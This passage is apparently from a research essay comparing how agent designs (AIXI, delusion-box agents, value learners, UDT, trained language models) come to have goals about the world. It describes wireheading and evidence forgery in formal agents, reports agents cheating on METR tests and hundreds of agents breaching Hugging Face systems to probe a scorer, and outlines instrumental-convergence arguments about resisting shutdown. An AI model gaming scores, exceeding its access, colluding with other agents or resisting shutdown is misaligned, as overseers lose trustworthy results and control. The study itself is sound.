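The sum runs over the remaining programs q, and the r's are the rewards that q would produce under the plan. A plan can make later actions depend on later inputs. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls this theory complete because it leaves almost nothing for a designer to specify. No computer can run AIXI, though programs can approximate it. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

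In the factory, the owner supplies the goal by connecting the camera count to the reward channel. Suppose the device jams at noon and AIXI can either clear the jam, which gives a count of 800 at closing time, or tape up the photograph. In some of its remaining programs, the reward follows whatever the camera records, so the photograph yields 5,000. In the rest, the reward follows the actual number of clips, so the photograph yields 400. If p is the share of weight on programs of the first kind, taping has an expected reward of 5,000p + 400(1 − p). This exceeds 800 when p is above about 0.087, so AIXI doesn't need to be confident that the trick will work. Nothing in its design favours the programs its owner had in mind.

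*universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI's task to raising bars on a screen as high as possible, whatever the bars were supposed to measure. AIXI passes Dai's test for a real-world goal, but only effects that reach it through one channel count toward that goal.

### Four agents with a delusion box

An agent can satisfy goals besides reward by tampering with its inputs. Ring and Orseau showed this with their delusion box, which sits between the agent and its environment. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on the next observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

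Their reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to return the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If the agent believes with probability p that the box exists, trying the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), where r is the average reward the agent expects from honest work if there is a box. The agent will therefore use the box if p is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 83% when r is 0.8. The true threshold may be lower, because this calculation credits honest work with the maximum reward if there is no box.

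The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the box could produce convincing observations in three steps, while real success would take eight. The agent then does better by using the box if p is above 2^(3−8), or about 3%. In this case, replacing reward with a goal gives the agent a stronger incentive to use the box, because the box produces the observations sooner than real success would.

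A prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to output a simple sequence, which it can predict without understanding the environment. A knowledge-seeking agent instead has utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of its history h, so it wants observations that rule out as many environments as possible. The agent learns little about the real environment from the box, which shows only what the agent has programmed, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

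Ring and Orseau mostly argue for these results without fully proving them. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows the environment will not use the box constantly, and they expect similar behavior from one that has to learn the environment. They also note that the reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world clearly. If the environment can rewrite the agent's code, this agent may come to behave exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The argument covers a simple case, but it gives a reason not to assume that an agent with a faked reward will be passive and ignore everything else.

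The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box even though its utility function takes only its own history as input. The agent evaluates that history using its beliefs about all possible environments, and a fake observation doesn't provide the information it values. But a factory owner can't use this agent to make paperclips, because its utility function can't include any other goal.

### Utilities over histories of actions and observations

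Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that rank *interaction histories*, records of everything the agent has done and observed. A utility function over these records can distinguish a count of 5,000 that follows honest work from one that follows the action "tape up the photograph". It can also prefer the delivery van to the furnace, because the record includes the controller's choice of chute.

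This gives the designer more to work with, but the utility function has to account for every form of cheating. If it penalises tape, the controller might turn the camera towards a warehouse full of paperclips. The programmer Alex Mennen argued in 2012 that instructions not to wirehead would have to be perfect, because an agent would exploit any flaw in them. Penalties also can't help when different outcomes leave the controller with the same record. Suppose the van driver delivers the clips on some days and dumps them in a river on others, and the controller never finds out which. Both outcomes then have the same utility.

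Dewey did not require designers to know the right utility function from the start. They could give the agent a pool of possible functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability, given the interaction history. The agent would then rate a history by its average utility:

Value(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich either at home or at work. The right utility function depends on where the person is, so the drone should change its goal when it learns the location. Being able to change its goal lets the drone ask for instructions and act on the answer.

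But the agent's actions can affect the evidence that determines its goal. Suppose the drone thinks that home and work are equally likely, can always reach the home, and reaches the workplace 70% of the time. A sandwich in the right place has a utility of 1. If the drone asks and gets an honest answer, its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If it can forge the answer "home", and its rule counts the forgery as evidence, its expected value from doing so is 1, so it forges the answer. A better rule would treat a forged message as no evidence, so that forging it and flying home would be worth only 0.5. Such a rule is possible because the history includes the forgery, but its writer must also anticipate other ways of influencing the answer.

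### Utilities calculated from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, responded to both of these papers by dividing the calculation into two steps. The agent uses its history to infer a model of the environment, then calculates utility from the states of that model. He introduced the idea with an example about his dogs, which he believed were resting in the kitchen because he couldn't see or hear them. He cared about the dogs themselves, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they were.

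To choose a model, Hibbard's agent looks for the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the history h. In his example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability gives them 0.125, so it would win if it were even one bit shorter. After choosing q, the agent calculates its utility:

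u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, such as the number of clips in the bin at each moment. Suppose a visitor has taped the photograph over the lens. The controller gives a 90% chance that the device kept running and made 800 clips, and a 10% chance that it jammed at 400, so the utility is 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 400 = 760. The camera count of 5,000 affects the utility only as evidence about what is in the bin. The controller would therefore gain nothing by taping the photograph over the lens itself, and a covered lens would make its later decisions worse.

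The agent has to learn the model, so the designer must write the goal before there is a model to write it in. Hibbard proposed giving the agent descriptions, such as text, pictures, sounds or measurements, and letting it match them to structures in the model it learns. The descriptions of a person could be a name, an address and some photographs. The agent would follow a training goal until its model was good enough, then switch to the real goal. Hibbard accepted that this cannot work if designers know nothing about the environment, but thought they know enough about the physical world.

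If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. The description could also match the wrong thing, such as a poster of paperclips. For a similar reason, one participant in the 2012 discussion of real-world goals doubted that valuing external reality would protect an agent from wireheading. Such an agent might develop delusional ideas about what external reality consists of, built from whatever its programmers had left unspecified.

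A bad model can also cause simpler failures. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard supported his design with two small examples, which show that an agent can have a learned model and a goal about hidden parts of its environment without preferring to deceive itself. He did not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion, and the examples provide much less evidence that the matching would work for paperclips in a real factory.

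Hibbard's agent avoids one difficulty of UDT, because its descriptions have to match only the model it considers most probable. A UDT designer needs a utility function that also works for worlds with unfamiliar physics.

Even with a correct match, the agent may still be free to interfere with whatever defines success. If its goal is to satisfy people, it might change them to make them easier to satisfy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) calls this "corrupting the reward generator". He proposes a utility function that evaluates the world at one time from the perspective of people at another. For example, it would evaluate a future in which the agent has drugged everyone into contentment from the perspective of people as they are today.

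### AIXI with a general utility function

AIXI already considers every program that might be its environment, which suggests a more direct way to give it a goal about the world. In December 2012, Mennen proposed replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that takes a program and the agent's actions as inputs:

V(plan) = Σ 2^(−length of q) × U(q, actions)

AIXI's usual formula adds up rewards over possible sequences of observations and uses the programs only to calculate the probabilities of those sequences. Mennen rearranged it so that the agent adds up utilities over the programs instead. U can then depend on everything that happens when a program runs with the agent's actions, including what the agent never sees. It could give a higher value to a program in which the driver delivers the clips than to one in which he dumps them.

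Mennen thought that such an agent would not wirehead. This is correct if U properly identifies paperclips in every program, but the formula assumes that somebody has already solved the translation problem. Like Kosoy, he had to assume that U was bounded.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, cite Mennen's proposal as an earlier alternative to reward, but their utility functions still take interaction histories as input. They prove that a version of AIXI has an optimal policy for any such function that is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. This excludes goals that an agent could put off forever, such as eventually pressing a button. In one of their discontinuous examples, first taking a certain action at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more step is always better and no policy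 is optimal.

Wyeth and Hutter's utility function can also cover histories that end. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations after a while, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. One interpretation is that the agent dies when the program stops. Another is that the program has failed to predict what comes next, so the agent should treat the rest of the history as unknown. In that case, Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the agent cautiously assume the worst possible continuation.

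Whether the end of the interaction means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives anything. Rewards are weighted by ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the safe action is better. If the end means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

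Designers therefore have to decide what the end of a history means before they can know how much risk the agent will take. Death seems the natural interpretation for a controller whose owner might switch it off, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the endings in AIXI's programs usually correspond to death. The utility function still depends only on the interaction history, so it must give a delivered load and a dumped one the same value whenever their histories are identical.

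### Utilities of events

Mennen's proposal and UDT both assign utility to complete accounts of what happens in a world. Demski argued against this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), calling the view he opposed "reductive utility". On this view, a world is basically a physical description, utility is a function of such worlds, and a computer can calculate that function to any desired accuracy. Anyone who holds this view faces the translation problem.

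Demski preferred the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events. An event can be anything the agent is able to think about, from "the device jams today" to a statement about quarks. The agent never has to specify a complete world, but its numbers have to agree when it divides an event E into cases, with and without A:

U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E)

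Suppose the controller gives a probability of 0.5 to running at high speed today. High speed with a jam has a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 300, while high speed without a jam has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 1,200. The utility of running at high speed must then be (0.2 × 300 + 0.3 × 1,200) / 0.5 = 840.

Demski also wanted to allow preferences that no computer can calculate from complete histories. In his version of the button problem, an agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history one day at a time can never conclude that the utility is −10, because the agent might press the button tomorrow. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent needs only a current estimate. If it begins with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button and 2^(−t−1) that it will do so on day t, its expected utility starts at 0. After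 one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to ⅓ and its expected utility to about −3.3. After three days, these figures are 1/9 and about −7.8. Pressing the button raises expected utility to 10, so the agent presses it at once.

Kosoy agreed that defining preferences is a real problem when the agent's picture of the world may change. She thought Demski's framework offered only a hint of a solution, because he hadn't described a language for events or a rule for revising their utilities, and hadn't proved that an agent using them would do well. She also denied that agents have to give up utility functions. A utility function can refer to large-scale objects such as people, and the agent can learn physics as a more detailed account of how they behave. Her infra-Bayesian physicalism was another way to keep utility functions.

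She answered the button example with a different set of beliefs, in which a computer program is chosen at random and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite series of days, but not the probability that the agent ever presses the button, because that is the probability that a random program ever stops. So assigning utility to events doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate the utilities it needs.

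Demski replied that he wanted to allow the widest possible range of coherent preferences, to avoid excluding any that humans have. Where no policy is optimal, he suggested trying to limit the agent's losses. He hoped that logical induction would supply a suitable way to revise expectations, but Kosoy was not convinced. Judging by their exchange, events are a promising form for goals in everyday concepts, but not yet a complete design. The framework also doesn't determine which events matter. "The camera shows 5,000" is as much an event as "the bin holds 800 paperclips", so the controller could still have a goal that leads it to tape up the photograph.

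### The utility function and updating are separate choices

UDT differs from AIXI in what its utility function takes as input and in not updating. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a way to separate these differences. It classifies decision theories by whether the agent updates on its observations and by how the agent connects its choice with an outcome. An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the world, while a causal agent considers only what the choice would cause. A functional agent considers what would follow if every instance of its algorithm made the same choice.

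The classification has two options for updating and three for how an agent's choice is linked to outcomes, which gives six theories. For example, an updating evidential agent compares actions by E[U | action, observations], while an updateless evidential agent compares policies by E[U | policy]. None of the six specifies the utility function U, so the classification does not determine whether an agent cares about paperclips or reward. MacDermott and colleagues treat Dai's UDT as updateless and functional, although they think he intended it to be evidential.

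One of their examples, Transparent Newcomb, resembles Schwarz's game with the demon. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the player can see into both boxes, one of which always holds $1,000. Updating agents who value only money would take both boxes even if they saw the million, so they seldom find it there and win $11,000 on average. Updateless agents with the same goal would leave the $1,000 if they saw the million, and they average $990,010.

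In AIXI's usual setting, the difference disappears. Wyeth and Hutter note that a policy that was best at the start remains best after the agent updates, except in cases with probability 0. The environments AIXI considers respond only to what the agent has actually done. Omega and the predictor with the boxes respond to what the agent *would* do on an input it may never receive, and an updateless agent can do better only in cases of this kind.

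One can now test whether the choice of what utility depends on is enough to give an agent a goal about the world. Suppose the device jams at noon, and the controller can clear the jam or tape up the photograph. On another occasion, it faces counterfactual mugging with the usual stakes of 100 and 10,000, in whatever it values, either paperclips or units of reward. Four controllers with accurate models would behave as follows:

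| What U counts | If the controller updates | If the controller is updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips in world programs | Clears the jam, refuses Omega | Clears the jam, pays Omega |
| Numbers in the reward channel | Tapes up the photograph, refuses Omega | Tapes up the photograph, pays Omega |

The updating controller that counts paperclips is a version of Mennen's agent, and it has a goal about the world without being updateless. Suppose it reads on a label that the left chute leads to the van, and becomes 90% sure that this is true. It then expects 0.9 × 800 = 720 clips to be delivered if it sends 800 left, and 80 if it sends them right, so it chooses the left chute even if it will never learn what happened to the clips. After Omega's coin lands heads, it discards the programs in which the coin landed tails and keeps its 100 clips.

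The updateless controller that counts reward can have the kind of utility function that UDT requires. Its U takes the execution history of every world program and adds up the numbers recorded as arriving in the reward channel, ignoring the paperclips. It adopts the policy "tape up the photograph after a jam and pay Omega after heads". Skipping the update helps it collect more reward across possible worlds, but doesn't make it value paperclips any more than before.

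Defining utility over world programs therefore makes a paperclip goal possible without guaranteeing one. What matters is which part of the history U counts. World programs may not even be necessary as the formal input. If the environment responds only to actions, an updating agent with a utility function over interaction histories can make the same choices as Mennen's agent, provided that it rates a complete history h by averaging over the programs that fit it:

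u(h) = Σ P(q | h) × U(q, actions in h)

Hibbard's calculation has nearly the same form, but uses a single model.

This substitute fails when Omega is involved. Suppose the coin lands tails and Omega sends any prize to a distant customer, so the controller never learns about it. Whether 10,000 clips arrive depends on what the controller would have done after heads, and its interaction history doesn't contain that information. To compare policies, the controller must look at what happens in the world programs. An agent can thus have a goal about the world and still update, but an updateless agent that cares about results it never sees has a good reason to define utility over world programs, as UDT does.

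The designs differ in several other respects:

| Design | What utility depends on | How designers specify the goal | Does it update? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Rewards received | By controlling the reward channel | Yes | The agent gains by seizing the channel |
| Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent | Prior probability of its own history | The goal is always knowledge | Yes | It cannot pursue paperclips |
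| Dewey's value learner | Actions and observations | With a pool of utility functions and a learning rule | Yes | The agent may influence what it learns about its goal |
| Hibbard's model-based agent | States of a learned model | With descriptions to match to the model | Yes | A description may match the wrong thing |
| Mennen's version of AIXI | A world program and the agent's actions | With a function that covers every program | Yes | Translation problem |
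| Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI | Actions and observations, including histories that end | With any continuous function | Makes no difference in its setting | Different worlds can leave the same history |
| Demski's proposal | Events the agent can think about | By assigning utilities to events | Either is possible | No agreed rule for revising utilities |
| UDT | Execution histories of all world programs | With a function over those histories, including any world weights | No | Translation problem and logical counterfactuals |

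## Goals in trained systems that contain no written utility function

AIXI, Hibbard's agent and UDT all compare their options using a written formula. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built around large language models, which contain no such formula. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a text into probabilities for the next word or part of a word. Developers make a language-model agent by connecting the model to software that carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Any goals the agent has beyond its instructions must come from training.

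### What reward does in training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next word in passages from an enormous collection of text, and software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more probable. The model learns to continue many kinds of text, written by people with very different aims. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a person, another model or a program scores them. Software then adjusts the weights to make responses with high scores more probable.

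These scores are the reward. AIXI predicts the reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, but a language model's reward only has to be used to update its weights. The model need not receive it, predict it or represent it as something to obtain, and after training the model can run without a reward. For example, Africa and Ting's models could learn to inflate their own grades without having high grades as a goal.

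Training can even lower a model's score. The LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which each prompt had the language model Kimi K2.6 play a game against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each response's grade was its average score against the other 15.

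Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. A cooperating response meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and gets a grade of (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting response meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and gets 24/15 = 1.6. The average is 0.75, and the software makes responses above the average more probable, so defection spreads. The average would be 1 if every response cooperated and 0 if every response defected. An agent that chose its responses to maximize the average grade would have cooperated, but the training pushed Kimi towards defection.

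High reward in training also doesn't show what a model is aiming at. Suppose the factory's owner replaces the controller with a trained network and uses the camera count as the reward. If nobody covers the lens during training, every action that raises the count also makes paperclips. A network that aims at paperclips would then get the same scores as one that aims at high counts, or one that has no aim and has learned a good speed for each sound the device makes. The owner might discover the difference only when the robot arm could reach tape and a photograph to put over the lens.

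### Whether a utility function fits a model's choices

When a model has no written utility function, researchers can ask it to make choices and look for a function that fits those choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They also swapped the order of the descriptions, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

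They then gave each description x an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x and y have mean utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

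Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three descriptions formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with a quarter if choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A simple calculation on the network's internal activity could also predict the utilities, so the network contains information about the ranking, but it may not use that information to make decisions.

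Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the OpenAI model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody is known to have written this exchange rate into the model, and the researchers suggest that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

Part of a good fit comes from how language models produce answers. When a model must reply with one label, it calculates a score for each label, s_A and s_B, and turns the scores into probabilities:

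P(A) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that economists already use this rule to model choice, with utilities in place of the scores. Any single answer therefore fits some pair of utilities, even if the network has learned nothing. It is more informative to test whether an option keeps the same utility when its rival, its label or the wording changes. The paper also distinguishes being coherent about the economic content of a choice from ignoring irrelevant features of the question.

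*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain models' answers. Seven models compared every pair of 50 items in each of several tasks, including which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, and which of two cities had more people. If there is one ranking and every item has the same kind of noise, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain, and controlling for the wording and order of the questions did not remove the violations.

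The rule is stricter than the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance and can break the rule without producing a cycle. But some answers contradict both the rule and the formula. GPT-OSS 20B, another OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking, however noisy, can produce this cycle.

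A mixture of rankings can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time, A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model was in effect using. For the car dilemmas, the estimate was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for a set of human answers. They suggest that models absorb incompatible values from the many people who wrote their training text and the many who rate their responses.

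Their own data make this explanation less certain. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.86 rankings for the populations of US cities, which have nothing to do with values. Patchy knowledge seems a more likely cause there, and something similar could explain part of the moral results.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) also tested single rankings, by fitting utilities to seven models' choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' results, because one ranking can predict most choices and still miss a regular pattern in the rest. Many of Zhou and Ackerman's options were numbers of lives saved, which may be easier to rank consistently than an athlete and an executive.

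Models are similarly inconsistent when they judge what someone else wants. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise models' answers to questions of this kind. Because the models were estimating human preferences, this is only indirect evidence about any preferences of their own.

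### What a fitted function ranks

Even a utility function that fit the model's choices perfectly would not show what the model values. The researchers had it choose between sentences describing outcomes, and a model that prefers the sentence about the parrot might value owning a parrot, or it might be giving the answer a pleasant assistant would give, or the answer that raters rewarded in training. All three would produce the same choices and the same fitted numbers, just as the camera's count matches the number of paperclips until someone covers the lens.

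The fitted function also covers much less than UDT's. "You receive a pet parrot" is true in many possible histories of the world, so it is closer to one of Demski's events than to an execution history. Choices among 500 such sentences don't determine how the model would rank two complete histories that differ in ways none of the sentences cover.

One way to learn more is to see whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman told models that they were in a competition, and that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model did each task once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other models judged the results without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could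 do better or worse work:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% |

Highly ranked outcomes made no clear difference to the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging the models to make an effort improved it in 25. A factory controller that valued paperclips would work harder if more paperclips depended on its work, so Zhou and Ackerman have good grounds for denying that a coherent ranking is enough to show a motive.

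Another possible explanation is that the models didn't expect the sponsor to pay. The harmful causes did affect the work, which suggests that models don't ignore consequences altogether. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the words without predicting any effect in the world.

### Pursuing a task and pursuing its score

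Dai's working definition depends on whether a system models its environment and acts for predicted effects. A one-letter answer provides little evidence of either, and longer tasks provide more. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. For example, if tests of a model's separate skills show that it could score 90 on a task that combines them, but it scores 60, the 30-point shortfall counts as a lack of goal-directedness. By this measure, most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

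In this method the experimenters supply the goal, so a low result could mean that the model has no strong aim or that it is pursuing a different one. In 2026, researchers found several agents that pursued a high test score instead of the task the test was meant to measure.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, met this problem when estimating the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On some tasks, Sol exploited faults in the test or used methods that the instructions ruled out. METR counts both as cheating, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

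The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, which shows how far a score can differ from the ability it represents. Leaving the attempts out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Cheating doesn't prove that the model valued its score. It may have learned in training that cheating brings high scores and repeated it out of something like habit, or it may have taken the task to be passing the test. METR thinks the wording of a prompt can affect how often a model cheats. A fixed utility function that counts only the score would not easily explain this, unless the wording also changes what the model expects to get away with.

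A more serious case has better records of the agents' reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

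An estimated 30–40% of the tasks in this test were impossible to complete as instructed, and many of the agents that began communicating had been given one. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that learning how the scorer worked was also the reason the agents gave most often for joining.

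These agents seem to meet Dai's definition. They modelled the scorer, ran experiments to improve that model, and chose actions based on how they expected the scorer to respond. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained their answers, but Dai requires only that an AI *generally* succeed in modelling its environment. They also made predictions about computers outside the test, so the relevant environment was larger than their assigned task.

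The agents' values are less clear. Some agents risked failing their own task, or ended their own run, to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it had already given up on passing, as some apparently had. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents. A researcher told them that the agents' training had included cooperation in certain cases, which might explain this inclination. A test score ordinarily doesn't change a model's weights, so the agents probably couldn't gain any reward in the training sense. A disposition left over from earlier training would explain their persistence, but the investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

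A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence post about the incident proposed a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and influencing the evaluator helped them do so. This fits if the task was to get a passing mark, but less well if it was the task in the instructions, because many agents kept working on the scorer when they were already confident that they couldn't complete that task. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view, so their account of what the agents did is probably more reliable than their account of why.

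### Stating a decision theory and following one

A language-model agent could pursue a goal with or without updating, so identifying its decision theory requires separate evidence. Most such evidence comes from variants of Newcomb's problem, which is the Transparent Newcomb game except that the box that may hold $1 million is closed. A one-boxer takes only the closed box and leaves the other, which holds $1,000.

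In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported that more capable models were more likely to one-box. The question set now called DTBench tests knowledge and attitudes separately. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers and another 130 ask for the model's own view or recommendation. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model that knows this much about decision theories can say what an updateless agent would do, but that doesn't mean it would act like one.

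One-boxing is weak evidence of updateless reasoning. The player observes nothing before choosing, so an agent that updates can also one-box if it treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did. The models may also have learned the answer from their training text. In the discussion of *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a commenter noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", the name used on LessWrong, although none of them had mentioned UDT.

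*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026. All seven took only the closed box when its prize was $1 million, but two switched to taking both boxes when the prize fell to $1,001. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that taking one box is worth about $991 (0.99 × 1,001) and taking both is worth about $1,010 (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001). DeepSeek then took both boxes, but Grok took only one.

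The post presents Grok's answer as the more principled one. But an updateless agent that values only money would compare the same two policies and take both boxes, because one-boxing earns more here only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. If Grok meant its calculation seriously, it was following the usual verdict on Newcomb's problem while ignoring the reasoning that supports it. The test used only a few prompts, so it is better evidence that a model can do this than of how often models do.

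Kimi's training provides firmer evidence of the connection between behaviour and stated views, because rewarding what the model did in a game changed what it said about philosophy. After learning to defect against its copies, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory, in samples of 1,000 answers. Causal decision theory recommends defection because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way.

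The trained Kimi's answers also depended on how the question was asked. When asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it never answered yes, and its reasoning mostly agreed with LessWrong that cooperation is rational. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Kimi's case is a reason not to use such answers to predict how a model would act.

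Ordinary reinforcement learning may also work against updateless behaviour. A trained model is a kind of policy, since its weights determine the probability of each output for every input. Suppose the model plays counterfactual mugging many times in training, and each game is scored separately. After heads, paying scores −100 and refusing scores 0, so training makes refusal more probable. The model receives the $10,000 only in games where the coin lands tails, and training credits that reward to what the model wrote after tails. The model therefore learns to refuse, although paying would earn more reward overall. Training that scored complete policies, or a strong influence from written arguments for UDT, could change this result.

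## Whether the formalism supports the argument that utility maximisers are dangerous

The best-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous predates today's language models and concerns agents that pursue a definite goal with great skill. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. None of this is part of the goal of winning at chess, but a robot that has been switched off can't win games, and one with more computing power may win more.

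In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not share people's goals. He also argued for *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, he added that the first machine far more intelligent than people might become too powerful for anyone to stop.

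Neither of them wrote the argument in exactly this form, but its main steps are:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise the expected value of a utility function about the world.
2. Under most such functions, an agent can expect more utility if it gains resources and avoids shutdown.
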